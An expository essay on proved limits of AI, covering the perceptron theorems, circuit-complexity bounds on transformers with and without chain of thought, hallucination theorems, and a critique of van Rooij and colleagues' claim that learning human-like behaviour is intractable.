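Lucas had to claim that people know the machine to be consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan make this doubtful premise explicit by building it into their definition of trust, and they say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every AI system. This makes the theorem sound, but it also limits the human advantage. The users prove that D stops only on the assumption that A is accurate. If that assumption is wrong, their proof does not establish that D stops. A can make the same conditional claim, "if I am accurate, D stops", without any risk.

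AGI needs neither perfect accuracy nor human-level reasoning in this sense. People make mistakes, so a machine that performs about as well as people may make them too, and the theorem then does not apply. The definition of human-level reasoning is also stricter than it sounds, because the system must handle every problem that any human can provably solve. Whiteley's sentence shows that even a mathematician who never said anything false could fail to meet it. If her colleagues trusted her completely, they could prove that she would never assert the sentence "she will never assert this sentence", but she could not say so herself.

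Two extensions deal with obvious ways round the result. The first concerns time limits and does not rely on infinite memory, which matters because the halting problem is solvable in principle for a finite machine. Panigrahy and Sharan let D ask A whether D will still be running after T steps, and make D stop at once if A answers yes. A yes given in much less than T steps would therefore be false. So an accurate A must either reply "don't know" or take almost T steps, while people who trust A have a short proof that D will still be running. The same holds for deciding whether one point in a network of size T can be reached from another, when a program describes the network.

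The second extension replaces certainty with probability. Suppose that whenever A says with some probability that a program stops, the program's real chance of stopping is within 0.25 of that figure, and likewise when A says that it does not stop. If A always finishes its own calculations, there is still a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99 but about which A always replies "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan's requirement is much stricter than ordinary calibration, because A must be nearly right about every program, including those written to trip it up. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance, even if a few of her forecasts are bad.

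They acknowledge that these are worst-case results and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem matters most to people who want a system that never errs and that its users can trust never to err. Such a system must answer "don't know" to some questions about programs that consult it, even though its users can work out the answers.

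## Proved limits of perceptrons and transformers

Lucas and Penrose tried to prove something about every machine that follows rules, but most of the limits researchers have proved about AI concern a single design. The best-known early examples are in *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book about a simple type of neural network. Its theorems are correct, but many readers took the book to rule out things that neural networks now do every day.

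### A single unit and exclusive-or

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s as a machine that learns to recognise patterns. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a number, called a weight, and adds the results to a constant, b. The unit outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The machine learns by adjusting the weights and b after mistakes.

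Exclusive-or is the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To compute it, a single unit would have to meet four conditions:

1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding conditions 2 and 3 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. By condition 1, −b is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, which contradicts condition 4. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no training method can find any.

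However, three units in two layers are enough. One unit computes h₁ from x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, so it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Another computes h₂ from x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The last unit takes h₁ and h₂ as inputs.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
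| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

### Parity and connectedness

Minsky and Papert studied machines more capable than a single unit. Their perceptron examines a picture made of black and white points through a set of detectors. Each detector can apply any yes-or-no test to the points it covers, and a single unit then weighs the results. The order of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any of its detectors covers. No limits could be proved without some restriction on the detectors, because one that covered the whole picture could compute the answer by itself. The two-layer network for exclusive-or is a perceptron of order 2.

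Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether the number of black points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron for parity on n points needs at least one detector that depends on all n. The proof averages the perceptron's score over every rearrangement of the points. The averaged score depends only on how many points are black, and it is a polynomial in that number whose degree is at most the largest number of points any one detector depends on. To give the right answers, the polynomial must change sign each time the number of black points goes up by one. It therefore changes sign n times, which requires a degree of at least n. A course chapter, *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, ranks this as the book's most important result. A web comment posted under the name Minsky calls it "fairly trivial" and the results on connectedness much deeper.

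Minsky and Papert proved that no perceptron can test whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, if each detector covers only a region of limited diameter. Their proof uses a long figure in two pieces. Changing either its left end or its right end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again. The figure is too long for any detector to cover both ends, so each change alters the score by the same amount whether or not the other is made. If b is the original figure's score, measured from the threshold, and w₁ and w₂ are the changes in score, the perceptron has to satisfy the same four inequalities as before.

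Limiting the number of points each detector covers, instead of its diameter, does not help much. On a picture of 100 by 100 points with opposite edges joined, a perceptron for connectedness needs detectors that each cover many hundreds of points. But some tasks that sound just as hard are easy. A perceptron can test whether a figure is convex by checking points three at a time for a white point on a line between two black ones. Papert (1988) said in *One AI or Many?* that more than half of the book was about what perceptrons can do.

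### The judgement about more layers

The theorems did not establish what networks with several layers of adjustable units could do. Minsky and Papert discussed these networks briefly and gave "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology, which is harsh, since Minsky and Papert labelled it as intuition and invited others to confirm or reject it.

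In a 1971 report they considered perceptrons whose detectors are themselves weighted units. They wrote that almost nothing was known about such machines, but that they believed them to be little better than low-order perceptrons. Parity is a counterexample. Such a machine can compute the parity of n points with n units, where the first outputs 1 if at least one point is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. If the outputs are weighted +1, −1, +1, −1 in turn, their sum is 1 when the number of black points is odd and 0 when it is even. No low-order perceptron can compute parity for large n. This construction is consistent with the parity theorem because every unit sees every point.

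Guerzhoy distinguishes two readings of Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. The narrow reading is that perceptrons with one layer cannot represent certain functions, and the broad reading is that networks with more layers cannot represent complex functions at any practical size. Minsky and Papert proved the narrow claim, but the broad one was a conjecture.

In 1969 nobody had a good general method for training networks with several layers. Back-propagation, which became popular in 1986, calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. Papert described a network that took 2,232 training examples to learn exclusive-or by back-propagation, which he thought laborious. He and Minsky suspected that the revival of neural networks rested on toy problems and that the method would scale badly. Engineers now use back-propagation to train language models, which have many layers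 and billions of weights.

In a web comment, Minsky correctly notes that back-propagation refutes none of the theorems, because they concern whether suitable weights exist, not how to find them. In an interview, he complained that colleagues believed a false rumour that the problem had gone away. He also makes a new claim in the web comment, that to recognise connectedness, a network without loops needs about as many layers as the picture has points. He admits that he has no decent proof of this.

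This is wrong, because a network can double the length of the paths it checks at each stage. It begins by finding which pairs of black points are neighbours. Two points are within two steps of each other if some third point is next to both, within four steps if some point is within two steps of both, and so on. In a picture of 10,000 points, no shortest path is longer than 2¹⁴ steps, so 14 stages of two layers each are enough. Each stage needs about 10¹² units, which is a large number, but it grows as the cube of the number of points, not exponentially.

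### The book's effect on research

In popular accounts, *Perceptrons* ended the first wave of neural network research by persuading American agencies to stop funding it. Papert admitted some hostility toward this research because he and Minsky thought it wasted money and effort. He also said that people read the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". He and Minsky, who were not neutral witnesses, later blamed the decline on the lack of a better learning rule.

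Symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programmers write down explicit rules, was gaining institutions and funding at the time. Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that this success produced the "official" reading of the dispute, according to which researchers had to abandon neural networks. Specialists interpreted the results in different ways.

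The timing also makes the book's effect hard to isolate. Minsky and Papert had published related work two years earlier, in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), and the book describes the results of hundreds of perceptron projects and experiments as generally disappointing. Some groups continued their work through the 1970s. The book probably discouraged funders, but nobody has shown how much of the decline would have happened without it.

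### Transformers that answer in one pass

Newer theorems of this kind concern the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the sequence, a layer combines information from other positions, a process called attention, and then transforms the result. One pass through all the layers produces one new token, and the number of layers is the same however long the question is.

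In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a rather weak class of circuits, called TC⁰, can do anything a transformer does in one pass. These circuits have a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates. Depth is the longest chain of gates, so the number of sequential steps stays the same however long the input is. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each can take any number of inputs.

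Merrill and Sabharwal assume that a transformer reading n tokens stores its numbers with a precision proportional to log n bits. They then convert the transformer into a circuit one layer at a time. Gates can compare all pairs of positions at once, and majority gates can do the counting that attention needs to average n numbers. Each layer becomes a block of fixed depth, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers becomes a circuit of fixed depth.

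TC⁰ includes parity and the multiplication of large numbers. It seems to exclude tasks with a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Suppose someone lines up five numbered cups and reads out a list of swaps. A child can find the final order by following the swaps one at a time. Most researchers think no TC⁰ circuit can do this for lists of every length, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that even whether TC⁰ contains every problem in P is an open question. So although a theorem places transformers in TC⁰, most claims about which everyday problems they therefore cannot solve depend on a conjecture about lower bounds.

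The proved limits also depend on the details of the mathematical model. A transformer with fixed-precision numbers, or one in which each position can attend to only one other, belongs to a weaker class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates and cannot compute parity. Working models, however, average over many positions. They also have a maximum input length, perhaps 256,000 tokens, whereas the theorems describe behavior as inputs grow without limit.

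### What intermediate steps add

A language model can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and use them as input for its answer instead of answering in one pass. Each extra token adds another pass through all the layers, so the longest chain of operations grows with the number of tokens written. For the five cups, the model can write down the order after each swap, and each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap.

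Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) showed that the gain from chain of thought depends on the number of steps. Later work has sharpened some of the results, which Kolaitis and Sengupta collect. The table uses their standard assumptions about precision and attention.

| Intermediate steps for n input tokens | What the transformer can compute |
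|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every task that needs only a fixed number of memory states, such as the cups, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything computable |

The last two rows come from showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, which moves a head along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The transformer has nowhere to keep the tape, so it writes a record of each move instead. To find the symbol under the head, it does three things:

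1. It adds up all the head's past movements to work out where the head is now.
2. It searches the record for the last time the head was there.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote at that time.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps, from n to n¹·⁰¹, lets transformers solve problems they otherwise couldn't. Earlier simulations, together with a classical theorem about computing time, had already shown this for a much larger increase, from t steps to t⁹.

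Le and colleagues refine this by padding the input with meaningless symbols, so that the same number of steps is smaller relative to the input's length. If a small increase in steps added nothing, they could use padding to show that the next small increase added nothing either, and so on up to the large increase. But the large increase is known to add something, so the small one must too. Unlike the claim about the cups, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

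These theorems establish whether suitable weights exist, but weights that exist may be hard to find. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their positive results do not show that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well. Similarly, showing that a two-layer network can compute exclusive-or did not provide a method of training it.

A proved limit on a class of machines applies only to machines in that class. The TC⁰ theorem applies to any transformer that answers in one pass, but it no longer applies when the same transformer can write out intermediate steps before answering. Engineers can also build models outside the class by using more layers for longer inputs, or by giving the model external memory or a tool such as a code interpreter.

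### Theorems on hallucination

Some recent theorems cover much larger classes of models. A language model hallucinates when it presents a false statement as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved that every computable language model must hallucinate for some possible set of correct answers. Their method resembles the proof for the halting problem. They list all the questions and all the models in some class that a program can enumerate, such as those that run in polynomial time. They then define the correct answer to question k as something that none of the first k models says, so every model on the list is wrong about infinitely many questions.

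The theorem holds however many layers or steps a model has. But the "truth" in the proof is an artificial function built to disagree with the models, so the theorem does not imply that any model must be wrong about chemistry or the date of a battle. The proof also treats "I don't know" as an error. The same construction works against a list of encyclopaedias or of people, so it gives no reason to think that machines will do worse than humans.

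In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues derived a more practical limit for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The argument assumes that the model's probabilities match the training text reasonably well.

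Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is avoidable. A system could look up the answers to a fixed list of questions, use a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use. They argue that models keep guessing partly because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem about accurate, trusted systems also allows the system to say that it doesn't know.

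### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reports an experiment and contains no impossibility theorem. Many commentators nevertheless treated it as proof that language models cannot reason. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

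Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

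Alex Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He argued that the longest solutions exceeded the output limit, and that models did well when he asked for a program that generates the moves. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. The Apple team had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. Lawsen later said he wrote the reply partly as a joke and it contained mistakes, but the point about the river crossings was right.

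In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests. The models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve it a few moves at a time, so the output limit does not explain all the failures.

A sudden collapse need not mean that a model has reached a fundamental limit. If a model got each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9 per cent of the time, it would solve the puzzle with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, in about 77 per cent of attempts. With 12 disks, which take 4,095 moves, it would succeed in less than 2 per cent. Most people would also lose their place if they had to dictate that many moves without seeing the disks.

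Engineers can reduce errors of this kind. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They limited each language model call to a single move and had several calls vote on that move. The instructions included the strategy, so the result shows that the system could carry out a solution reliably, but not that it could discover one.

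### Systems that stay inside the class

Engineers often have reasons to keep a transformer within TC⁰. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once because no position has to wait for another to finish, and this parallelism also keeps its depth fixed. A chain of thought has to be written one token at a time, which takes longer and costs more. If a developer wants instant answers from a single pass, or from only a handful of intermediate steps, the model is still subject to the TC⁰ limit, and more training data will not remove it. Longer chains let a transformer solve more problems, but Le and colleagues' theorem implies that for any fixed allowance of at least n steps, some problems need a larger one.

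## The 2024 claim that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable

A theorem about the limits of learning itself would apply to every machine that acquires its abilities from examples, including designs that nobody has thought of yet. Engineers could not get round it by changing the design, as they can with the limits of perceptrons and transformers. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove such a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. According to their abstract, building a system with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Their theorem holds under a standard assumption, but it concerns a much wider problem than learning to behave like a person.

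### Dr. Ingenia's task

The Ingenia theorem takes its name from Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who wants to build AGI by machine learning. She collects examples of what people do, and a learning method turns them into a program. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. A distribution D determines how often each pair occurs, and she can draw as many pairs from it as she has time for.

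Real engineers train their systems largely on material from the internet, often with no record of who produced it or in what circumstances. Van Rooij and colleagues give Dr. Ingenia much better conditions. Her examples contain no errors or irrelevant details, and she can draw them at random without bias. She can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. The method may fail most of the time, and when it succeeds, its program need only act like a person slightly more often than chance. She also knows that a suitable program exists, because van Rooij and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation.

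These concessions are meant to strengthen the result, because if even Dr. Ingenia's task is intractable, the messier task real engineers face should be at least as hard. She may also assume that every program she considers runs quickly, so the difficulty is in finding the right program rather than running it.

### The formal problem

To prove anything about this task, van Rooij and colleagues had to define it mathematically. They represent situations as strings of n bits, so n measures how complicated the situations are, and behaviours as strings of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set that people might show in situation s. A program that chose behaviours at random would pick one from Bₛ with probability |Bₛ|/|B|, the number of behaviours in Bₛ divided by the number in B.

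They call the problem AI-by-Learning. Given a number K and a way of drawing examples from D, the learner must find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

when D supplies the situations. A(s) is what the algorithm does in situation s, so the left side is the probability that it does something a person might do. On the right, ε(n) is the margin by which it must beat chance. The learning method has to find such an algorithm with a probability of at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. K represents the memory available for storing the program.

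This is a very low standard. Suppose situations have 1,000 bits, only one of two possible behaviours is human in each situation, and ε(n) and δ(n) are both 1/n. Then Dr. Ingenia's method is good enough if one attempt in 1,000 produces a program that behaves like a person 50.1 per cent of the time. According to the Ingenia theorem, no method can meet even this standard in polynomial time.

### The proof

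The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could also quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem from 2022 work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. Researchers already have good reason to think nobody can solve that problem quickly.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, a source produces examples, each consisting of a string x of n bits and a label y that is either 0 or 1. The solver also receives a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

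- Perfect: some efficient program of at most k bits always gives the right label.
- Chance: no program of at most k bits, however slow, does noticeably better than guessing. Its probability of being right is at most 1/2 + 1/N, where N is 2 to the power n¹⁻ᶜ and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 10,000 and c is 0.5, 1/N is about 10⁻³⁰.

The solver has to work out which case it is from the examples alone. Labels produced by a short program can look like coin tosses to anyone who has not found the program, and there are about 2ᵏ programs to try. Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP, including the puzzle of the 300 switches.

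The reduction goes as follows.

1. Suppose that some method, L, solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings x as situations and the labels 0 and 1 as the two possible behaviours, set K equal to k, and run L on examples from the source.
3. Test the program that L produces on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the best program.
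5. If the best program clearly beats 50 per cent, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case a good program exists, so each run of L finds one that beats chance with probability at least δ(n). If δ(n) is 1 in 100, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is only about 1 in 23,000. A million fresh examples are more than enough to distinguish a program that is right 51 per cent of the time from one that is right 50 per cent. In the chance case no program of the permitted size does noticeably better than guessing, so L cannot find one. The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially, so the procedure would solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which means L cannot exist.

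Van Rooij and colleagues describe the task as provably infeasible, but their proof depends on an unproved assumption. NP-hardness rules out fast methods only if some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, even by programs that make random choices. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and most researchers believe it.

The theorem's limit is also on computing time rather than data. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up would take astronomical amounts of both, but a simple count shows that the number of examples needed can be manageable. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, or about 2 × 10³⁰¹. A program that is wrong at least 1 per cent of the time has at most a 10⁻⁴³⁶ chance of getting 100,000 random examples right. So if a perfect program of that length exists, almost any random set of 100,000 examples is enough to rule out every program with an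 error rate of 1 per cent or more. Testing every program, however, would take far too long.

Step 2 also restricts the proof by setting K equal to k. The chance case excludes only programs of at most k bits, so a longer program might still label the examples well. The proof therefore does not cover an engineer who accepts a program longer than the shortest one that would work, and engineers usually have no reason to insist on the shortest.

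### From the theorem to a forecast

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that AGI is possible in principle but deny that it is feasible in practice. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even to have one complete human capacity such as language or reasoning. They argue that dividing the job into parts does not help, because a fast way to build and combine the parts would also be a fast way to build the whole.

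They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human only until somebody tests them rigorously, and they argue that cognitive scientists who treat these systems as models of the mind will end up with a distorted picture of human thought. They also object to AI companies that call AGI inevitable. They argue that anyone who says this must have a tractable procedure that is certain to find AGI if it exists, and that the theorem rules out such a procedure.

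They are right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. But even if the theorem did concern human behaviour, it would not support a forecast about the next few decades, because intractability is about how the work grows as n increases. A method that takes 1.001ⁿ steps is exponential, but it needs only about 22,000 steps when n is 10,000. When n is 100,000, it needs more than 10⁴³. A forecast would require the value of n for everyday human situations and the actual rate of growth, and the theorem provides neither. The online essay *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a similar point, that complexity theory mainly describes how fully general solutions behave in the limit.

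Van Rooij and colleagues also write that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem. This is hard to believe. If a behaviour is a typed reply of 20 characters from an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 3 × 10²⁹ possible replies. Even if a trillion of them were sensible answers to a particular question, a random reply would have a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁸ of being sensible. A chatbot that answered one question in a hundred sensibly would do far better than chance. The theorem is about what happens as n grows without limit, so no test of a chatbot can refute it, but nor can it show that today's chatbots fail.

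### The change of distribution

The most serious problem with the proof is that the examples in step 2 have nothing to do with people, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published his paper in 2026.

Dr. Ingenia needs a method that learns from the distribution of human behaviour. In step 2, the same method has to learn from whatever source the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, which could be any distribution from which a fast program can generate examples. A method that works on human behaviour might well fail on such a source, and the procedure would then give wrong answers about Perfect-vs-Chance. Dr. Ingenia could therefore have her method without contradicting Hirahara's result. The mistake is easy to miss because van Rooij and colleagues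 use the letter D for the human distribution when they introduce the problem and for an arbitrary one when they prove the theorem.

The appendix to their paper deals with this by requiring that the method learn "regardless of the distribution D". The proof works with that requirement, but AI-by-Learning then becomes the problem of learning every efficiently computable function from examples, and is no longer specifically about human behaviour. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some easily computed functions are hard to learn.

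Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would make it intractable to learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. No step of the proof uses any fact about people, so every step works as well as before if we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label". But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that classified ImageNet photographs well.

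Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example, telling dark pictures from bright ones. If each point in a picture has a brightness from 0 to 255, a program can average the values and check whether the result is above 128. The time this takes is proportional to the number of points, so the task stays easy for pictures of any size, and so does learning it from examples. Yet the same substitution would "prove" that learning it is intractable. This example avoids the possible objection that ImageNet is a fixed collection, while intractability is about problems of growing size.

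### Worst cases and typical cases

A proof of P ≠ NP would establish little about AGI because it would be a worst-case result, and the Ingenia theorem has a similar weakness. It scores an algorithm on situations drawn at random from the distribution D, so a few very hard situations make little difference to the score, but it is still a worst-case result about D. It shows that for every fast learning method there is some distribution on which the method fails. To show that AGI by learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues would need to prove that every fast method fails on one particular distribution, that of human behaviour.

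Guerzhoy compares this to claiming that a particular SAT puzzle must be hard because SAT in general is hard. Suppose each condition in the 300-switch puzzle involves at most two switches, such as "switch 5 is on or switch 80 is off". A fast method exists for all puzzles of this kind, however many switches they have. Someone who knew only that the puzzle was an instance of SAT could not tell whether it was easy.

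The same gap undermines the idea that Dr. Ingenia's task is an easier version of the real one. Perfect data and a low standard make it easier, but requiring her method to cope with every distribution makes it harder, possibly much harder. Van Rooij and colleagues do not show that the concessions outweigh this requirement, so the difficulty of her task is not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one.

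Given the standard assumption about NP, the theorem refutes the claim, which enthusiasts sometimes make, that a good enough learning method could quickly learn anything from enough data. But building AGI does not require such a method.

### No free lunch

No-free-lunch theorems help explain why we can infer so little about a particular distribution from a claim about every possible one. According to these theorems, all learning methods do equally well on inputs they have not seen, if we average over every function they might have to learn.

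A small example shows why. There are eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111, and 2⁸, or 256, functions that assign 0 or 1 to each string. Suppose a learner sees the correct outputs for 000, 001, 011 and 111, and has to predict the outputs for the other four strings. Whatever the outputs it has seen, 16 functions fit them, and these functions give every possible combination of outputs on the remaining strings. For each remaining string, 8 of the functions output 0 and 8 output 1, so any set of predictions is right for two of the four strings, averaged over the 16 functions.

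Now suppose the output depends only on how many 1s the string contains. Only 16 functions are of this kind, because the output for each count from 0 to 3 can be 0 or 1. The learner has already seen one string with each count. If it gives strings with the same count the same output, it gets all four predictions right. The table compares this learner with two others.

| Learner | Average score over all 256 functions | Average score over the 16 functions that depend only on the count |
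|---|---|---|
| Assumes that strings with the same count have the same output | 2 out of 4 | 4 out of 4 |
| Always predicts 0 | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Assumes that an unseen string has the opposite output to the seen string with the same count | 2 out of 4 | 0 out of 4 |

The learner that counts has a useful inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs some such bias, because the four examples alone do not favour any of the 16 functions that fit them. Whether the bias helps depends on what the world is like. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in a picture, so what it learns about edges in one corner helps it everywhere else. This bias works well for photographs, where objects look much the same wherever they appear, but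 poorly for data in which position changes meaning.

The Ingenia theorem is not a no-free-lunch theorem. In its perfect case, a short and efficient program is guaranteed to exist, which is already considerable structure, and the obstacle is the time needed to find it. But knowledge of a problem can shorten a search as well as improve a guess. The forum post *computation complexity of agi design* argues that trying every possibility is the only way to search if the possibilities are completely unstructured, and that real problems have some structure.

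Human behaviour has plenty of structure. In Guerzhoy's example, people's chess moves nearly always obey the rules, which excludes most of the distributions that the proof allows. He accepts that nobody may ever find a good inductive bias for learning human behaviour as a whole, but he knows of no proof that finding one is impossible. Whether learning from experience works depends on the universe we live in, so an argument that it cannot work here needs evidence about this universe.

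### Barriers to a repair

A corrected theorem would have to be about human behaviour, so it would need a mathematical definition of "human-like". Without one, D is not a mathematical object, and nobody can show that a hard problem reduces to learning from it. Guerzhoy considers the reply that human behaviour is so varied that D is almost arbitrary. He would find a proof of this very interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues do not give one. Their proof does restrict D to distributions from which a fast program can generate examples. This is a weak restriction, because a fast program can also generate gibberish that no person would type.

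Known examples of unlearnable distributions come mostly from cryptography. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string that looks random, and it is designed so that nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. Nobody has shown that human behaviour naturally contains anything like this.

Another way to repair the proof would be to look for a subset of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow instructions, including instructions for computing a hash function. If they can carry out any algorithm, some of their behaviour must be as hard to learn as the hardest algorithm.

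Guerzhoy doubts this for several reasons. People have limited working memory, so they generally do long calculations with pen and paper. Learning becomes easier if the training data include these written steps, and the problem may become unnatural if they are left out. For example, a person can encipher a message with a one-time pad, a secret list of random letters used only once. No learner could predict the enciphered message without the pad, but neither could another person, and nobody would say that person lacked general intelligence.

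People may only ever carry out algorithms that are already known, or close to known ones. Programmers have probably written code for the complicated ones, and learning them would be much easier from data that included the code. So a repair along these lines has to show that people do the unlearnable things, and that learning them matters for AGI. Even if the repair identified the right subset, an engineer could give the machine a calculator or a code interpreter instead of making it learn the algorithm from examples of its output.

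None of this proves that learning human behaviour is tractable, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. Whether it is tractable remains an open question.

### Later statements of the theorem

Van Rooij and her colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these objections. After Guerzhoy's preprint came out, van Rooij and Guest repeated the result in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* without citing him. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning creates AGI, and that AI systems cannot possibly approximate human thought and behaviour in any reliable way. They use the theorem to argue that psychologists should not replace the people in their experiments with AI systems.

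In a footnote, van Rooij and Guest accept that AI systems may predict or imitate what people do on well-circumscribed tasks, and say that the theorem rules this out only in a "domain-general sense", meaning across the whole range of human activity. This could answer the ImageNet example, because labelling photographs is a narrow task, but the formal problem does not distinguish narrow tasks from general ones. It consists only of strings of bits, a distribution and a limit on the length of the program, and a narrow task can have all of these. To use the distinction, van Rooij and Guest would need to define domain generality mathematically and prove that it makes learning hard.

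"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" also gives reasons for keeping people in psychology experiments that do not depend on its theorem. For example, an AI system can predict what people do without working as they do, just as a tide table predicts the tides without explaining them. This is a good reason for psychologists to be careful about replacing participants with AI, but it does not affect whether a machine could do what people do.

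### Other arguments about what machines can learn

In his 2026 classification of arguments against language models, Guerzhoy treats the Ingenia theorem as a typical argument about learnability, meaning an argument that a machine could not learn a suitable program even if one could exist and run fast enough. He finds that a surprising number of other sceptical arguments are also about learnability. Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that human-level language requires a world model, an internal representation of how things in the world behave, and that language models have none. Judea Pearl has made a similar argument about reasoning over the effects of interventions. Large neural networks can in principle represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so Guerzhoy thinks the real question is whether training on text would produce the right ones.

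This finding partly reflects how Guerzhoy sorts the arguments. If a sceptic says that language models lack some mechanism, as sceptics often do, he counts it by default as a claim about learnability. Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, often compared them to n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length, however much data it has, so Guerzhoy classes this instead as an argument about what the models can represent. Fodor's main argument was about intractability. He held that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem (roughly, working out what an action leaves unchanged), which is intractable in general. Since Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly, Guerzhoy reads him as saying only that human-level language may be intractable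 for machines.

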